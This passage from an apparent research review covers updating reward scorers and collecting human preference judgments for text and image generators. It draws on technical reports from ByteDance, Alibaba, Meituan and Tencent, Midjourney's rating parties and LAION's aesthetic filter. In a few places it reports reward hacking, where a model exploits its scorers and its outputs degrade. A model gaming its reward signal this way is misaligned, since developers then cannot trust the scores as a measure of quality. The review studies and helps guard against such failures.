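If a scorer becomes unreliable because the generator has changed, the obvious remedy is to collect new judgments on the latest outputs and update the scorer. The most detailed test of this concerns text, not images. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained one language model to write short stories and another to plan research on AI safety. A stronger language model played the part of the human expert. The basic procedure is:

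1. Train the model on the scorer's marks.
2. Stop when the expert's marks start to fall.
3. Have the expert judge a sample of the latest outputs, with written reasons.
4. Update the scorer with these judgments and continue.

A scorer can learn from the judgments through better grading instructions or through training on the expert's full written assessments. In the second case, the researchers updated the scorer at regular intervals rather than waiting for a decline. The table shows each version's improvement as a percentage of the improvement achieved when the expert marked every output.

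| Scorer | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| New grading instructions | Up to 35%, with a fiftieth of the expert judgments | Up to 35%, with a thirtieth |
| Training on written assessments | About 80% with a twentieth, 100% with a third | 100% with a tenth |

Giving the scorer new instructions helped mainly the first time, and for the research plans it was no better than leaving the scorer unchanged. Retraining the scorer worked much better, but only if it learned the expert's reasons. A version that learned only the expert's scores matched the expert well after each update but became unreliable again within 200 training steps. Image scorers such as PickScore also learn from people's choices without reasons, so updating them might help only briefly unless people explain what is wrong with a picture.

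The updates are also difficult to time. In this study, the expert's marks began to fall at very different points in different runs, and the damage was hard to reverse. When Ye and Benton used new grading instructions, they therefore checked progress regularly with about 100 expert judgments. They used most of their judgments for these checks and for choosing between versions of the scorer.

Even a perfectly up-to-date scorer would not keep a model's outputs from becoming less varied. When the researchers trained directly on the expert's marks, without a scorer, the outputs eventually became repetitive, and the researchers had to decide by hand when to stop training.

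## What deployed image generators and public datasets show

People's choices reach deployed image generators in two ways. A developer can collect judgments on its model's images and train the next version on them. Users also publish the images they like, and some of these end up in the training data of later models even if no one plans it. Deployed systems involve far more people and images than the experiments do, but companies disclose only part of what they do and usually change many things between versions.

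### Human judgments in production training

*Seedream 2.0* (2025), the technical report on an image generator from ByteDance, describes a loop much like the one Ye and Benton tested on text:

1. Tune the generator to raise the marks of the existing scorers.
2. Have people judge the tuned generator's images, and use their judgments to train a scorer that recognises its typical failures.
3. Tune the generator again with the new scorer, and repeat.

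For Seedream 2.0, ByteDance trained separate scorers for matching the prompt, for beauty and for text inside the image. It reports that alternating between tuning the generator and updating the scorers was more stable and easier to control than updating the scorers continuously. Its description of the loop doesn't include the number of rounds or the gain from each. Seedream 2.0 came first overall in both Chinese and English in a public vote with more than 500,000 comparisons, but the vote compared finished systems from different companies, so it can't show how much the loop contributed. The scorers' marks also rose steadily during tuning, but over-optimization would produce the same rise.

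Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a simpler method. The model makes several images for each prompt, and annotators pick the best and the worst or mark them all as unsatisfactory. Some prompts come with a high-quality reference picture. If the model's images are much worse than the reference, annotators pick only the worst one, and the reference is used as the winner. As in SPIN-Diffusion, the model can then learn from a picture better than any it has made. Most of the preference training is DPO on these pairs, followed by a smaller stage that uses an automatic scorer.

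In *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), Meituan's LongCat Team had annotators rate six candidate images per prompt from 1 to 5. The team dropped images rated 3 and paired the good ones with the bad ones for DPO. It also tried several rounds of DPO, and reports that DPO greatly reduced the share of bad images. As bad images become rarer, later rounds need more prompts to produce the same number of pairs, because a prompt without a bad image yields no pair. If the six images are independent, about 74% of prompts have at least one bad candidate when a fifth of images are bad, but only about 26% do when 5% are bad.

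Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes two stages of DPO, the first on a large set of pairs and the second on a smaller, carefully selected one, followed by several stages with scorers. More than 100 professional evaluators compared the finished model with HunyuanImage 2.1 on 1,000 prompts, and it had a relative win rate of 14.10%. If this means wins minus losses and there were no ties, version 3.0 won about 57% of the comparisons. But version 3.0 also has a new architecture, built on a language model with 80 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show whether the human choices caused the gain.

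The clearest comparison before and after preference training comes from Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*. They used a public arena, where users vote between anonymous images, to test the same Alibaba model with and without this training. Its Elo rating, which measures relative strength, rose from 1115 to 1193 for generating images and from 1256 to 1349 for editing them. These gaps imply that the tuned version should beat the untuned one about 61% of the time at generation and 63% at editing. The voters had no part in the training, so this is good evidence that people preferred the results.

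The evidence for human judging in rounds is weaker here, because automatic scorers judged everything the generator made during training. Annotators marked images from a pool of leading models to train the aesthetics scorer. The votes also compared single images, so they can't be used to detect a loss of variety.

Xu and colleagues ran into several of the failures known from smaller experiments. When they trained on all 40 denoising steps, the model learned to exploit the scorers and its images deteriorated within a few iterations. They then trained on a subset, mainly the early, noisy steps. DiverseGRPO found that early steps account for most of the variety among images, so training mainly on those steps could make the images less varied.

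The results also depended on where the researchers used classifier-free guidance. Without it, the scores rose steadily, but the model lost the ability to draw requested styles and well-known people. With guidance in both generation and training, the images collapsed. Training succeeded when they used guidance only to generate the candidates. Black and colleagues had found almost the opposite, since their images deteriorated until they also trained the guided prediction. The two teams used different models and update rules, so a developer would have to test both settings.

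### Midjourney's rating parties

Midjourney asks its users to rate images before it releases a new version, in events it calls rating parties. These go back at least to version 5, when a user, Buntworthy (2023), shared pictures from a rating channel. According to *V8 Rating Party!*, Midjourney's invitation to the first round for version 8, users see two images at a time, made from random community prompts, and click the one they find more beautiful or skip the pair.

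Midjourney collected ratings for version 8 in four rounds. The first deliberately showed plain or even bad images to help the system learn what the community wants. The second, described in *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)*, collected choices for one day to improve the text in images. Its instructions still asked which image was more beautiful, so a user following them literally could pick an attractive poster with a misspelled word. The third round, announced in *V8 Rating Party*, focused on what is good. The final round showed strongly different styles to calibrate personalization, which adapts the generator to each user's taste.

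Showing bad images on purpose fits the theory, because selection has an effect only when the images differ in reward. Midjourney explains in *Video rating party! Round 2* that giving the model more freedom to fail also lets it learn a wider range of beauty from users. But Midjourney also says the images in these events don't represent the model it is about to release, so the parties differ from the simple loop in which people choose among the latest model's ordinary outputs.

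Midjourney continues to collect users' preferences after releasing a model. In *V8 Alpha*, it asked users to mark their own images as liked or disliked, and called this the best way to help improve the model. Crosley (2026), in *Midjourney V8 Prompting*, dates the alpha to 17 March 2026. In *Update on V8 Development*, Midjourney then thanked users for their feedback and announced a large new training run, partly to improve the default look. Later, in *High-res rating*, it asked users to rank images at full 2K resolution, which earlier rating parties had never used, ahead of updates to versions 8.1 and 8.2.

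Midjourney thus runs something close to deliberate rounds of retraining, with its customers as judges. It doesn't explain in the notices how it uses their choices to change the weights. It could use them to train a scorer, select training images or supply pairs for DPO. The notices also don't include the number of raters or any measured gain. The default look of version 8 was still unfinished after the four rounds before release, but Midjourney described version 8 as an entirely new model, so the ratings may have had a lot to correct.

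Users' shared taste does seem to shape Midjourney's images. According to the news site The Decoder, chief executive David Holz said the recognisable "Midjourney look" arises because the model follows the community's general preferences when it fills in details that a prompt leaves open. Retraining in rounds on a single reward pooled across users would produce the same effect, but Holz was not describing a test of such a loop.

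Midjourney's personalization fills the gaps according to the individual user's taste instead. The Decoder reported that it initially required at least 200 ratings or likes. Version 7 was the first to have it on by default, according to Slashdot's *Midjourney Releases V7, Its First New AI Image Model*. In the theory's terms, each user gets a separate reward, so an unusual taste doesn't have to compete with the majority's, but the pictures one user sees could still become more alike.

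### How users' picks enter public datasets

JourneyDB, the dataset of enlarged Midjourney images that Ferbach and colleagues describe, is the most direct example of how this retraining can happen without being planned. The loop is complete only if a later Midjourney model trains on these images. When another company's model trains on them, it learns some of the preferences of Midjourney's users, but Midjourney's own model doesn't change.

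Simulacra Aesthetic Captions influenced later models less directly, because its ratings were used more widely than its images. Biderman, in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, describes over 238,000 images generated from more than 40,000 user prompts, with over 176,000 ratings from 1 to 10. The raters were users of the bot that made the images, so they were already interested in image generation in 2022, when few others were. They agreed to put their prompts, outputs and ratings in the public domain. Taylor and colleagues found that a small group of them gave most of the ratings. Because there are fewer ratings than images, at least about a quarter of the images have no rating.

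LAION used these ratings to filter pictures from the web. The first version of its predictor, described in *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022), learned from only 5,000 ratings and then selected 120 million images. The second version also learned from more Simulacra ratings and from ratings of photographs and logos. Schuhmann's team tried several kinds of network, and some predicted the ratings slightly more accurately than the simple linear one they kept. They chose the linear one because its rankings looked best to them, so their own taste also influenced the filter.

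The team applied the second predictor to 2.37 billion images with English captions.

| Minimum predicted score | Images kept | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

The makers of Stable Diffusion trained its first version on images that a predictor had scored 5 or higher. That predictor was trained partly on people's ratings of images from early generators. This is only partly a self-consuming loop, because the selected images were mostly ordinary web images, though Ferbach and colleagues point out that they also included generated ones.

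A filter for beauty can also change who appears in the training data. Taylor and colleagues examined the set of 1.2 billion images and found that the predictor disproportionately kept images with captions mentioning women and disproportionately removed those with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people. The CIFAR-10 experiment that rewarded a classifier's confidence had a similar side effect.

The predictor was still in use three years later, when the LongCat Team used it to discard pretraining images that scored below 4.5. This threshold removes about half of the images in LAION's collection, so its effect is probably milder than that of Stable Diffusion's filter.

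The same team limits the more direct route, which is training on AI-generated images. It found that even a small fraction of these images in the training data gave the model's pictures a "plastic" or "greasy" texture, so it built a detector to remove them. It adds generated images only later, during fine-tuning, and people select those by hand. In the reinforcement learning stage, one of the scorers is a detector of AI-generated images, which pushes the model towards the texture of real photographs. If the detectors work, these measures should limit how much the model inherits from published AI images, but the taste of the 2022 raters can still influence the model through the LAION predictor.

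### What an enlarged image reveals

Enlarging an image is a less clear sign of preference than a vote in a Midjourney rating party, where users answer a definite question. A user may enlarge an image because they like it best, need it for a project, want to inspect a detail or find it funny. Explicit votes can reflect such motives too, and Midjourney's video notice asks raters not to pick extremely broken videos just because they are amusing. Users may also like images they don't enlarge, since one good picture is often enough.

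If these other motives are systematic, retraining reinforces them as if they were preferences. Suppose users like detailed scenes and simple icons equally, but give a detailed scene three times the weight when choosing what to enlarge, because an icon looks fine at a small size. This is the two-type example from the theory with a reward gap of ln 3. If detailed images start at 10% of the output and the model trains perfectly on enlarged images from pools of four, their share reaches 51% after three rounds, even though users don't like the new output any more than the old.

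Active users also have more influence on a dataset of enlarged images, because each image they enlarge is another training example. The dataset reflects what users ask for, so a subject that few of them request will be rare however good its pictures are.

*Image Generators in the Arena*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, suggests that enlargement choices can give a generator valuable feedback. To use them, a training method needs some assumption about the images that users didn't choose. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, avoid rejected images altogether. They assume only that the chosen images have at least as high an average reward as the current model's own:

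$$\mathbb{E}_{\bar x\sim \text{chosen}}[r(\bar x)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(x)]$$

Their method, Diffusion-DRO, keeps a recent copy of the model, $\theta$, while it trains new weights, $\phi$. Apart from a threshold, the loss at one noise level is

$$\lVert \bar\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\phi(\bar x_t,t)\rVert^2 \;-\; \lVert \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \varepsilon_\phi(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

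The first term is ordinary training on a chosen image with noise $\bar\varepsilon$ added. The second term rewards the new model for predicting different noise from the copy's on a picture that the copy is generating. The threshold stops rewarding the new model further once the two terms are far enough apart. The program regularly replaces the copy with the latest weights. Wu and colleagues report that their results scored higher on PickScore than those of leading existing methods more than 70% of the time.

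The assumption concerns averages, so a few careless clicks do little harm. It is reasonable for images that users have just picked from the current model's output, as long as they picked what they liked. It becomes doubtful when the picks are old. A generator from 2026 may produce better pictures than the ones Midjourney users enlarged in 2023, and the method would then train it to move away from those better pictures. SPIN-Diffusion has the same weakness. The assumption also doesn't prevent the problem in the icon example, because users there like both kinds equally and the inequality holds exactly.

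### Similarity between successive generators

If retraining on preferred outputs narrows the range of deployed generators, successive versions might produce increasingly similar images. Some users have this impression. The blogger behind thesephist made a few hundred images with DALL-E 2 and Midjourney 6, found Midjourney's more crowded with detail, flatter in colour and more literal, and noticed the same tendencies in other recent models. This is one person's judgment, and it concerns differences between companies' products as much as change over time. Measuring the effect would require many images per prompt, with the same prompts for every version, to distinguish a loss of variety within a version from a growing resemblance between versions.

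Even a clear trend would have several possible causes. When Midjourney made version 8.1 the default, it told users that the new default's look remained consistent with version 7. Crosley describes the change as a step back from the "hyper-polished" look of version 8.0. The similarity between versions 7 and 8.1 is therefore at least partly a product decision, and users' complaints or ratings may have contributed to it.

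Architecture and data also change. Holz called version 7 a "totally different architecture", according to Slashdot. The LongCat Team limits art, cartoons and anime to about 0.5% of its early training data because a larger share made photographs less realistic. It also uses other models to rewrite its captions at four levels of detail. Either practice could shift a generator's default style without any user choosing an image. The portrait scorers in Qwen-Image-2.0-RL explicitly reward facial attractiveness. If faces from several generators came to look alike, instructions of this kind could be the reason.

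Companies have little commercial reason to train a second copy of the model on randomly picked images, the control needed to isolate the loop's effect. Meituan's releases allow a partial test because they include both the finished LongCat-Image model and a version from before its final fine-tuning and preference training. Outsiders can compare how varied the two models' images are, although the difference would include the effect of the fine-tuning data. The LongCat Team expects a difference, and it builds its image editor from the earlier version because it considers the heavily tuned ones too narrow to learn new tasks well.
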